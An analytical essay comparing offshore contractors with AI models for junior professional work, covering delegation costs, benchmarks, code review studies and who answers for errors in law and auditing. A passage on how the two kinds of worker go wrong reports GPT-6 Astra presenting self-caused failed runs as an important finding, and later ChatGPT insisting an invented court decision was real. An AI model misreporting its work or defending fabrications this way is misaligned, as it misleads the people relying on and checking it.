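The formula leaves out two things. Under a fixed-price contract, the vendor may have to redo bad work for free, which would lower the cost in the example to $750, but the client still has to check the work again. Employees also need instructions and make mistakes, so doing the work in-house would cost more than $1,000.

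### Whether offshoring saved money

*Cost Savings in Global Software Engineering* (Šmite, Calefato and Wohlin, 2015) reviewed more than 500 papers about developing software across several countries and found little firm evidence on whether it saves money. Most of the papers mentioned economic benefits, but only 14 presented evidence that a company had or had not saved money, and the two results were about equally common. None gave the salaries, staff numbers and productivity figures needed to check the calculation. Commenting on the review, Tormod Svensen of DNV GL Software said his company once tried sending only the coding abroad, but spent so much time writing specifications and verifying the results that it gained nothing.

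Individual results vary widely. At Philips, the electronics company, a study of more than 200 projects found that spreading development across sites cost two to three times as much as keeping it in one place. Another study, of 48 projects in Europe, Asia and the Americas, reported savings of at least 10% in every one. An American telecommunications company saved a great deal when two sites in the United States shared a project, but it saved nothing when the next phase went to India.

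Some of the papers linked large savings to simple, well-defined work, as the formula would predict. Evidence from the phone maker Nokia only partly fits this. All three of its basic projects saved money, but so did six of nine moderately complex projects and four of six complex ones. The reviewers found no pattern that explained which projects saved money.

They recommend paying offshore developers for results rather than by the hour. One study they cite found that engineers in Malaysia, who were paid half as much per hour as their Irish colleagues, often lacked the technical knowledge and experience for the work and so produced less per hour. Paying for results makes the vendor bear the cost of slow work, but the client still pays for the time it spends explaining the work, which is where much of the German firm's money went under its fixed-price contracts.

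Surveys of managers suggest offshoring cost most companies about what they expected. Larsen (2016), in *Failing to Estimate the Costs of Offshoring*, asked Danish and Swedish firms about their most recent move of work abroad. Of 224 moves, 27.6% cost more than the firm expected, 60.3% cost about as much and 12.1% cost less. Firms that underestimated the cost by more also rated the results lower on a scale that combined quality, productivity, flexibility, profitability and cost.

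This link was weaker where the firm had split the work into self-contained pieces with manuals and fixed procedures, and stronger where the two sides had to stay in constant contact. Larsen's explanation is that a self-contained unit can deal with a cost overrun by itself, while constant contact draws the rest of the firm into the problem. But the same manager usually reported both the surprise and the results, so a disappointed manager may have rated both worse. About 62% of the moves were production work, such as assembly, which is a poor guide to auditing or programming.

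Larsen, Manning and Pedersen (2013), in *Uncovering the hidden costs of offshoring*, studied administrative and technical services, which are closer to junior professional work. They measured how far firms' actual savings fell short of what the firms had expected. The gap was larger when the tasks and the firm's network of sites were more complex, and smaller when the firm had offshored before or had considered how the pieces would fit together. They also mention a saying from earlier research that some firms "went for price, stayed for quality", so offshoring could also turn out better than expected.

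### Offshored audit work

Audit firms have an advantage over the German financial firm because reviewing junior work is already part of their business. *Offshoring of audit work in Australia* (2017), which drew on interviews with auditors, found that offshoring was pervasive among the large firms. The auditors considered the offshore work lower in quality, but it was cheap enough that their firms could review it more thoroughly and still make more profit. Smaller firms did not offshore because they lacked the expertise.

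The formula shows how both can be true. In the example, one more hour of checking per attempt raises the cost of the task from $800 to $925, which is still $75 less than doing it in-house. If the extra hour finds the errors, the audit does not have to be worse even though the work is. The interviews cannot establish that it does, because they record what auditors thought of the work, not how many errors remained after the review.

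The Australian auditors mentioned the difficulty of finding staff as well as cost, and in Britain staffing appears to have become the main argument for offshoring. For *Common considerations for outsourcing and offshoring*, ICAEW, the accountants' professional body for England and Wales, spoke to senior staff at five larger and mid-tier firms. They described outsourcing and offshoring as critical to providing high-quality audits, because regulators were demanding more work and many firms had been unable to replace the qualified staff they lost after the pandemic. These firms were defending their own practice, but they have a point. If a firm cannot hire an employee to do the ten-hour task, the alternative to offshore work may be a rushed check or no check.

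ICAEW adds that larger firms have recently sent most of their additional offshore work to other firms in their own international networks, which have more reason than an outside vendor to protect the shared name. The teams still need to be coordinated. Audit firms appoint people to connect the teams at home with those abroad, and a research summary from the American Accounting Association reports that these people struggle to keep the two sides aligned. The role sometimes makes the division worse.

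Offshoring can also shift oversight costs to others. SMSF Adviser's *Auditors warn on compliance risks in offshoring* concerns Australian accountants who have their clients' books prepared abroad. If the books are poor, the auditor has to keep going back with questions, and a simple audit can take twice as long as it should. The accountant saves money on the books, while the auditor spends the extra time and may charge the client for it.

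### Why the costs fell over time

On wages alone, a company could hope to cut its hourly costs by up to 90%, according to *What's the True Hourly Cost of Offshoring?* (Šmite and van Solingen, 2015). The study compared a Dutch software company's own team with its team at an Indian vendor, and added the costs of teaching, travel, misunderstandings and staff turnover. The offshore team's true hourly cost took three years to become comparable with the Dutch team's, and the company took five years to get close to breaking even. These figures come from one company, and some are estimates based on people's impressions, but the review by Šmite and colleagues also found that savings could take two to four years to appear.

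The largest cost to control was the time that new people needed to learn the work after others had left. In the example of the ten-hour task, suppose a new team needs 40 hours of teaching from the client before it can start, and each task then takes an hour to explain. If the team does 20 tasks, the teaching comes to two hours per task, S is three hours and each task costs $800. If an equally able and conscientious team leaves after ten tasks, the teaching comes to four hours per task, S is five hours and the client saves nothing.

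A vendor's experience with the client also lowers oversight costs, because the client has already done some of the teaching. The German firm's customer-access project needed a fair amount of knowledge about the firm, but its oversight cost was low. The vendor's project leader already knew the firm's applications and how they depended on each other, and a colleague from the earlier project knew how they connected. Maria Larsson, who ran software development at an Ericsson research centre in Germany, commented on the review by Šmite and colleagues that she had seen offshoring save money where the companies had built a long-term partnership and given each side its own area of responsibility, which reduced the need to coordinate.

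A stable team did not always keep oversight costs low. Staff rarely left the current-account project, where the vendor put its turnover at 7 to 8%, compared with an Indian average of about 30%. A member of the client's team who always dealt with the same people saw their work improve. The project's oversight cost was still high, because there was so much to learn about the old system and the vendor's earlier work for the firm had been very different.

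Vendors also had reasons to let people go or move them on. The vendor on that project told Dibbern and colleagues that it needed turnover to bring in fresh people. The researchers thought the eagerness to learn that helped the programmers understand the client's systems also made it hard for them to stay on routine work. *The Offshoring Elephant in the Room* (Šmite, van Solingen and Chatzipetrou, 2020) still described high turnover as an often overlooked cause of poor quality and unexpected costs. The vendor on the payment platform told its client to get used to turnover, saying nobody could ask a person to spend years on one project.

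## Quality and oversight costs when AI does the work

Using AI avoids the problem of workers who quit or want more interesting work, and one attempt at a task often costs a few dollars where a vendor would charge hundreds. The client still has to explain the task and check the result. Applying the delegation formula to the same ten-hour task shows how much explaining and checking matter when the work itself is almost free.

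The task costs $1,000 in-house and $800 through the vendor abroad, with the client's time valued at $100 an hour. Suppose an AI company charges $5 an attempt (P = $5), the client takes one hour to explain the task (S = 1), and half the attempts are acceptable (q = 0.5). If checking each attempt takes two hours, the total cost is $100 + ($5 + $200)/0.5 = $510. If checking takes four hours, the total is $100 + ($5 + $400)/0.5 = $910, and the vendor would have been cheaper.

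Only $10 of either total goes to the AI company, so a free model would save the client just $10 more. When P is near zero, the formula is approximately w(S + V/q), and the total depends almost entirely on V/q, the hours of checking per acceptable result. The table gives the total cost for other values, still assuming $5 per attempt and one hour of explaining.

| Checking time per attempt | 25% acceptable | 50% acceptable | 80% acceptable | 95% acceptable |
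|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $320 | $210 | $169 | $158 |
| 2 hours | $920 | $510 | $356 | $316 |
| 4 hours | $1,720 | $910 | $606 | $526 |

The formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. But a model that fails because the task is too hard for it will probably fail again, so the client does better to give the task to an employee after one attempt. If half of all tasks go to an employee this way, the average cost is $805 with two hours of checking and $1,005 with four, which is slightly more than never using AI. If the employee can repair the failed work in three hours instead of starting again, the average with two hours of checking falls to $455.

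### How often the work is acceptable

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), one of the hardest recent tests of AI agents that write software, measures whether the maintainers in charge of a project would accept, or "merge", an agent's change to it. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The criteria cover correctness, style, test quality and whether the change sticks to its purpose, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which presented the first version. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero.

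In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. Grok 4.7 was third among the listed models, at 28.6%. These scores include partial credit, so they are not merge rates. A blocked change earns nothing and any other change earns at most full marks, so the share of changes that cleared the blocking criteria is at least as high as the score.

The prompts leave some requirements unstated, as a colleague's request would. A prompt may describe a bug in one piece of code when similar code nearby has the same bug, and a careful programmer would fix both. Cognition's team writes that models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints. The German firm had the same problem when it sent its billing project to India. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial reason to stress what a model leaves undone on its own, but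 the outside maintainers built the tasks.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on regular work at Epoch AI, a research group, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the models' work by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks like data analysis than on tasks that needed judgment or a sense of the house style.

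Epoch would have rejected this work or sent it back for revision every time if an employee had handed it in. In the formula, q was therefore zero for unedited work, and the models produced drafts that someone had to repair. The zero is partly due to how Hong and colleagues chose the tasks. They dropped one, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

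*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the widest test of AI on paid work, compared AI agents with freelancers on 240 finished projects, including floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The project's results page, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives the details. The freelancers, found on Upwork, had taken a median of 11.5 hours per project and earned a median of $200. Each agent got the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then voted on whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

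The best agent produced passing work on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since. In the second round, the agents also had better software and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The spending limit rose from $30 a project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. Some of the gain therefore came from better tools and higher spending, which a client could also pay for.

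If the AI company in the first example charged $150 instead of $5, the ten-hour task would cost $800 including two hours of checking, the same as the offshore vendor. The researchers set $150 as the limit for each attempt, high enough that most projects would stay under it, but it is three-quarters of what the median freelancer earned.

The Center for AI Safety also found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken the freelancers longer. If the chance of success is about the same for a four-hour project and a forty-hour one, a client saves far more by handing over the longer one, provided that checking it does not take ten times as long.

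The overall rate is a poor guide to any particular profession. Much of the index is 3D design, animation and audio, which require skill with specialist software, and an agent that fails at those may still test cash balances well. The index is also easier for AI than office work would be. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its projects are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. The freelancers, like the AI, had little more than the brief to work from, and the index leaves out work that involves talking to the client.

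### What happens to review time and rework

Field studies can show whether checking takes as much time as the formula suggests it could, and the best ones concern software, where firms keep detailed records. A programmer normally submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads and then approves or returns. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million events from 718 firms, including code changes, task records and calendar entries. Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so they could compare what changed at firms that had just adopted one with what changed over the same period at firms that had not.

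The tools made programmers more productive at writing code, but only part of the gain reached the finished software. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In the formula, V went up and q went down. Chen and Stratton have since extended the data to August 2026. The new sample contains 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms (Woodruff 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*).

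A review can take longer because there is more to read or because the reviewer is busy, and only the reading time counts toward V. Waiting still does harm, and it is a sign that reviewers' time has become the limit on output. If a firm's senior programmers can spare 20 hours a week for checking, each attempt takes two hours to check and half are acceptable, they will approve five changes a week whether the agents submit ten or a hundred. An hour of senior time is then worth more than the $100 the formula assigns it, because no change can be finished without it.

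AI can also do some of the reviewing, but it has not clearly made it easier for reviewers to keep up. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) covers a November study in which Kaia Newman and three colleagues interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Developers said AI review made their own reviews faster and better, but those who used it had as much trouble keeping up as those who did not. The bots took over low-level checks while the number of pull requests grew, and some developers stopped reading their own code before submitting it.

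When an author submits code without reading it, a colleague has to spend the hour the author saved, so part of the extra review time is work that authors used to do. The measures that developers rated most helpful all take place before a human reviewer opens the pull request. A survey cannot show whether those measures would clear the backlog, and teams that were already overloaded may have been the quickest to adopt review bots.

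### METR's trial and its follow-ups

The best-known experiment on AI and programming time tested the tools of early 2025, so its results are now mostly out of date. METR paid experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although both the developers and outside experts had expected AI to speed up the work. The developers' detailed knowledge of their projects, which the models lacked, put AI at a disadvantage.

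A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time taken to finish tasks by 18% for the ten developers returning from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% increase in time, so neither estimate rules out a slowdown.

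METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could cut from 20 hours to two. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

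METR (2026) used 5,305 records of work with the coding agent Claude Code to estimate that seven of its own technical staff finished tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster with the agent in January 2026. It used a language model to guess how long each task would have taken without AI. The staff chose which tasks to give the agent, so these may be the tasks that suited it best, and the estimates leave out work they did without it.

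Time saved can also overstate what an employer gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. A researcher may use AI to build in an hour an interactive data display that would have taken two days by hand. Without AI, the researcher might not have built it at all, in which case the employer has gained the display but has not saved two days of work.

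### How the two kinds of worker go wrong

Like the programmers who worked for the German firm, models often fail to disclose gaps in their knowledge. The AA-Omniscience test measures how often a model answers a factual question wrongly when it could have declined to answer. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter, reports that this "hallucination rate" was 50% for Claude Opus 5, 14 points higher than for an earlier Opus model. Factual questions are only a rough guide to how an agent behaves in the middle of a job. The German firm's remedy, having the programmers explain the instructions back, is quicker with a model, which can list its assumptions within a minute.

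Programmers who stay remember what the client taught them, including things nobody meant to teach. An agent usually lacks this memory, as Spinellis noted, so it starts each task knowing only what its instructions and files contain about the client. The client can write each lesson into a file that the agent reads every time. This works well for rules that someone can state, such as how the client records a deposit in transit. It would have helped less with the German firm's old current-account system, because the business unit itself had forgotten the rules, although an agent could at least have read all of the code.

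A client can also keep using its written lessons when a model is replaced, whereas an offshore team that leaves takes what it learned with it. Developers replace their models every few months, and the new model may be better in general but worse at something the client depends on. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Fable 5 on the newsletter's general index even though its hallucination rate had risen. The client therefore has to test the work again whenever the model changes.

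The mistakes also differ in how easy they are to spot. The offshore programmers' misunderstandings usually became clear once the client saw partial results. Early AI failures were even more obvious, and anyone opening the files could reject them in a minute. When Scale AI's staff sorted the failed projects from the first Remote Labor Index models, 45.6% were of poor quality, often childlike, 35.7% were incomplete, and 17.6% had technical faults such as empty or corrupt files. Some projects failed in more than one way.

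Newer models make mistakes that take longer to find. One project in the index called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which only someone who opened the 3D file would know. In the Epoch test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader would have to check the settings to see that the finding was false.

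Neither case shows whether the model was reward-seeking or just wrong, and the client pays for the checking either way. The trend could cancel some of the benefit of better models. If q rises from 50% to 80% but the remaining errors are hard enough to find that checking takes four hours instead of two, the cost of the ten-hour task rises from $510 to $606.

Finally, a programmer who misunderstands one bank's interest rules harms only that bank. But if 20 audit firms use the same model to compare deposits with bank statements, and it overlooks a certain kind of forged statement, all 20 may miss the same fraud even if none of them is careless. Comparing results with another firm that used the same model would not reveal the error. Once somebody finds the fault, however, the developer can correct it for every client, whereas each offshore team has to learn from its own mistakes.

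### How well people catch the errors

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Most of the changes had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified. METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted, and the maintainers did not know which changes came from AI.

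The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human changes, so METR treated 68% as the ceiling. Relative to that ceiling, about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests would still not have been merged. Some only had poor style, but others broke other code or did not fix the problem. Human reviewers catch errors that automatic tests miss. They also disagree with one another, since one maintainer would have turned down nearly a third of what another had approved. For a client, q therefore depends partly on who is checking.

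This kind of study treats the reviewer's verdict as correct, so it cannot show what reviewers miss. Cognition's work on FrontierCode gives some indication. Its staff and the maintainers audited the human-written solutions they planned to use as references. Real projects had already accepted these solutions, but the audit often found subtle cases that they handled wrongly. In 80% of the tasks, the final reference solution differs from the one the project had merged. Some of those differences may be matters of taste, but ordinary review had evidently let real faults through, including a security hole that an AI agent found during the audit. These faults were in human code, and there is no reason to think that reviewers do better with code written by AI.

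High agreement among reviewers can be weak evidence that their judgments are reliable. Scale AI reports that the evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly every project failed, and evaluators can agree almost always by rejecting nearly everything. Judging will get harder as more of the work comes close to being acceptable. The theory of moral hazard predicts that reviewers will also be less attentive by then, because they will seldom find anything wrong.

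Missed errors can determine whether AI saves money. If one in 50 accepted tasks contains a missed error that later costs $10,000, the expected cost of the $510 task rises to $710. At one in 20, it rises to $1,010, and doing the work in-house would be cheaper unless employees make such errors too.

### Better models, automatic tests and AI reviewers

There is good reason to think these costs are temporary. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about nine months. The price of a given level of ability is also falling. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5 on the newsletter's index and cost $2.03 a task instead of $2.75. METR does not regard the rejected changes in its review study as a limit on what models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their work after a review. The latest model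 in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR notes that newer ones might perform differently.

Automatic tests can cut checking time too. Suppose the client spends ten hours writing tests for a kind of task that comes up 50 times, which adds 12 minutes of specifying to each task. If the tests cut checking from four hours to an hour and a half, the cost per task falls from $910 to $430. For a task that comes up only once, writing the tests would raise the cost to $1,410. Routine junior work is a good candidate for automatic tests because it is repetitive.

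The objection to relying on tests is that they check only what somebody thought to specify. Cognition's team cites a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose prompt names the functions to build, the cases that don't have to work and the exact speed to reach. A model can do well on such a task, but a person had to make all of those decisions first, and in much professional work they are the hard part. METR's maintainers would have rejected half of the changes that passed the tests, and those changes would have been accepted if the tests were the only standard.

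Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI warns that the tests attached to open-source changes are sometimes too strict, because their writers wanted to confirm one particular solution rather than every correct one. METR found little of this in its sample. Of the 27 problems that maintainers checked, only one had an AI change that failed the tests but that they would have accepted. Such errors make AI look worse than it is and make the client pay for another attempt when the first was fine.

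An AI reviewer might catch problems that tests miss because it does not need a complete list of requirements in advance. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent that opened the project files and decided whether a client would accept the work. After the researchers had adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The researchers blame the AI reviewer's weak grasp of professional software, which also holds back the agents it was judging. For example, it might accept a bathroom design because the picture is attractive, without opening the 3D model.

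Even a lenient AI reviewer can save time if a person makes the final decision. The reviewer passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, but only 6.25% of all its projects were acceptable, so at most about a third of those passed were acceptable. A person who checked only the passed projects might find one good project in three, compared with one in 16 among all of GPT-5.5's work. The saving would be smaller if the AI reviewer also rejected some good projects, and the person would still have to open the files.

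## Who answers for delegated work that goes wrong

Reviewers and automatic tests miss some errors, so a firm that delegates junior work will sooner or later give a client or a court something false. The best-documented error of this kind is the false citation. Suppose a lawyer in Chicago has a brief, a written argument for a judge, drafted by either a contract lawyer in Hyderabad or an AI model. In both cases the draft cites a decision that no court ever made, and the Chicago lawyer signs and files it. The opposing lawyer looks for the decision and cannot find it.

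### Accountability, cause, liability and supervision

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or firm to explain a result and bear its consequences. In both versions the Chicago lawyer is accountable, although she did not invent the court decision. The judge will want her to explain the brief, and her client will expect her to put it right.

Legal liability is narrower, covering only what a court or regulator can make someone pay or suffer. If the Chicago lawyer withdraws the citation at once, the client may have lost nothing and have no claim for damages, but the lawyer still owes the client and the judge an explanation. If the client does lose money, the lawyer's insurer may pay, but the judge will still expect the lawyer to explain how the citation got there.

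A lawyer's duty to supervise concerns the care she takes over someone else's work, whatever the result. Under the conduct rules that most US states follow, a supervising lawyer must make reasonable efforts to see that the people working for her behave properly. She answers for another person's misconduct only if she ordered it, approved it, or knew of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. A lawyer who chose a good contractor, gave clear instructions and checked most of the citations may have met that duty, though she would still have to correct the brief.

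Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a case in which a court penalized a lawyer but not his firm. The lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, filed a brief with quotations that did not exist. When he learned that they were false, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court made him pay $2,500 himself. It did not sanction the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

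### The rules for lawyers

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that the filing's legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. She certifies this even if she did not write the draft herself.

Professional ethics add duties about choosing and overseeing the drafter. The American Bar Association's *ABA Formal Opinion 08-451* (2008) allows lawyers to outsource work, including legal strategy and court papers drafted by foreign lawyers, provided the outsourcing lawyer "remains ultimately responsible" for competent service. The association's ethics committee advised checking references and backgrounds, and considering interviews with the principal lawyers. For sensitive information, it suggested investigating the provider's premises,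 computer network and perhaps its rubbish disposal. A lawyer hiring abroad should also find out whether the country trains and disciplines its lawyers well. If it does not, she may still hire them but must check their work more closely.

The committee's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the same conduct rules to generative AI. It refers back to the advice on outsourcing, which includes checking a vendor's credentials, its security and the legal remedies available if the vendor breaks the agreement. In 2012 the association had made it easier to extend the rules to AI by changing the heading of the rule on supervising nonlawyers from "assistants" to "assistance". Both opinions are only advisory, because lawyers are bound by the rules of their own state.

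| Subject | Outsourcing (Opinion 08-451) | Generative AI (Opinion 512) |
|---|---|---|
| What the lawyer must find out | The worker's training, background and professional discipline | What the tool can and cannot do |
| How much to check | More where training or discipline is weak | Depends on the tool and the task |
| Client's confidential information | Informed consent before it leaves the firm | Informed consent before it goes into a tool that learns from its inputs |
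| Fees | Normally cost, plus a reasonable share of supervision | At an hourly rate, only the hours actually worked |

The advice on AI tools and the advice on offshore vendors differ most on checking. Opinion 512 says a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if she has first checked its summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate. Past performance is a better guide to a tool than to a vendor, because the vendor can send different staff, although a developer can also replace a model. The Chicago lawyer has no excuse in either version of the example, since she could have looked up the citation in a minute.

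*Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known American case, came close to combining the two versions. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, did his research with ChatGPT. He was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so Peter LoDuca, his colleague of more than 25 years, signed the papers. LoDuca did not read the decisions they cited, several of which ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, even though LoDuca had relied on a colleague rather than on ChatGPT. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he faulted the lawyers for failing to check its work and for standing by the invented decisions after the court questioned them.

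In the English case *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), a solicitor relied on research that his client had done, partly with AI. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist. The High Court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on his client for the accuracy of legal research, and referred him to his regulator.

### How many false citations courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI made up. It held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). About two-thirds are American, according to an October count by Vaquill, a legal software company, partly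 because American court records are easy to search. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 cases in the United Kingdom by late October, including suspected ones.

Quarterly case counts have started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 for the fourth by late November. He mostly credits better models and tools, and he does not regard the problem as a major one. The fall may turn out smaller than it looks, because he keeps finding older cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 at the end of 2025. His 2026 cases add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years, so he must have added more than 200 of those since.

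The database includes only errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about, so it cannot show how often AI invents citations. Nor can it show whether contract lawyers do so more or less often, since nobody appears to keep a similar record for them. The cases do show that judges hold the person who files responsible, and that penalties vary. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 false items and referred him to the bar. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

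### The rules for auditors

In an American audit of a listed company, the firm signs the report and the engagement partner, who leads the audit, is responsible for the whole team's work. The PCAOB's supervision standard requires the partner, or people helping the partner, to instruct staff, have them raise significant problems, and review their work. The partner must supervise more closely where the risk of a serious misstatement is higher or the staff are less skilled.

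For the PCAOB's *Observations From the Target Team's 2022 Inspections* (2023), inspectors reviewed 20 audits of newly listed companies, 16 of which used shared service centres, and visited the big four firms' centres in the United States and India. No firm kept high-risk work from its centres, and some centre staff worked on complex or judgmental areas. But the US team remained responsible for all the centres' work, and no firm let a centre employee act as the final reviewer. The inspectors found no deficiencies in the use of the centres.

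That is more reassuring about the arrangements than about the work, because the staff looked at only 16 audits and were mainly trying to understand how the centres operated. The staff also noted that larger teams asked for the same centre staff from year to year. They thought this might have improved quality, and the German financial firm's managers would have agreed.

The PCAOB has no equivalent rule for AI. Its latest technology amendments concern computer analysis of data, and CalCPA, the California accountants' society, notes that they explicitly exclude AI-specific uses. There is also no formal safe harbour, meaning a procedure that protects any firm following it. Firms assume existing standards permit AI if they validate it. When PCAOB staff asked large firms about generative AI in 2024, some said their employees could use it for administrative documents and first drafts of memos, according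 to Going Concern, an accounting news site.

In November 2025, PCAOB board member Christina Ho called for clear guidance on how firms should validate models, document their use and control quality, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). Seven months later, the subject was still an open-ended research project, according to Thomson Reuters. The board has since asked the public what to work on, and in its list of possible projects it describes data and technology, including AI, as a "critical emerging issue", Thomson Reuters reports. An amended standard on firms' quality control takes effect on December 15, 2026, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*.

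Responsibility for an audit is clear even without a rule on AI. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, summarises the board's position as saying that AI does not change who is responsible for the audit. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs, whose standards govern most audits of private companies, issued guidance warning that AI can distort evidence and judgments unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and professional scepticism (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). But auditors have not been told how much checking is enough, and will learn this from inspections after the audit.

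The independence rule for centre staff complicates the argument that a good worker needs a stake in the result. Auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit, because they would then have a financial stake in a good result for the company. One firm that the PCAOB visited automatically compared the hours centre staff charged to each audit with the shares they held. A model owns no shares, but its developer may sell to the company under audit or depend on its investment.

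### What the firm can recover

The Chicago lawyer's position under the rules is the same in both versions, but the versions differ when she tries to find out what happened and get her money back. The contract lawyer may say that she copied the citation from an old brief, so the firm would know to check every other brief that used it. Or she may admit that she used a chatbot, which is now a likely explanation.

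Asking a model to explain a mistake is less useful than asking a contract lawyer. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether a decision it had invented was real, it replied that the decision was real and could be found in the standard legal databases. A model's explanation of its mistake is also generated text, and may have nothing to do with the cause. But a firm that keeps its records knows what instructions and files the model had. It can also run the same task 20 times to see how often the error returns, which it cannot do with a contract lawyer.

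Offshore work and AI differ less in the discipline available to a lawyer than one might expect. The association's committee observed in 2008 that a firm can discipline or fire a temporary lawyer working under its close control, but ordinarily cannot do so to a vendor's staff. The Chicago lawyer has to rely on the vendor to discipline a contract lawyer, or on the contract lawyer's bar if there is one. If she uses a model, she can change the instructions, switch to another supplier or stop using AI.

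The vendor's contract may include an indemnity (a promise to cover losses caused by the vendor's mistakes) and may require it to carry professional insurance. Outsourcing vendors limit their liability, often to a year's fees, but a large client can negotiate the limit. The American Bar Association warned that recovering losses may be hard in practice if the vendor's country does not offer prompt and effective legal remedies.

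AI companies have mostly offered standard terms. In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend customers against claims that the output infringed someone's copyright, but did not promise that the output was accurate. They generally capped their liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI told individual users to check the output before relying on it, and capped its liability to them at $100 or a year's payments, whichever was more. The companies may accept copyright claims but exclude errors partly because the cost of an error depends on what the customer does with it. For example, an invented court decision costs nothing in a private chat but may cost $10,000 if the customer cites it in court.

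A liability cap based on fees also loses value as the work gets cheaper. Suppose a client has the earlier ten-hour task done 50 times a year, and one accepted result in 50 contains a missed error costing $10,000. The offshore vendor receives $250 for each acceptable result, or $12,500 a year, and the AI company receives $10, or $500 a year. If each supplier covers such losses up to a year's fees, the vendor covers the whole loss, provided it pays without a dispute. The AI company covers $500, and the client bears the other $9,500, or $190 per task. With two hours of checking per attempt, a task done by AI then costs $700 instead of $510, against $800 through the vendor, so the AI's advantage shrinks from $290 to $100. The AI company might not pay even the $500, since the actual terms disclaim accuracy.

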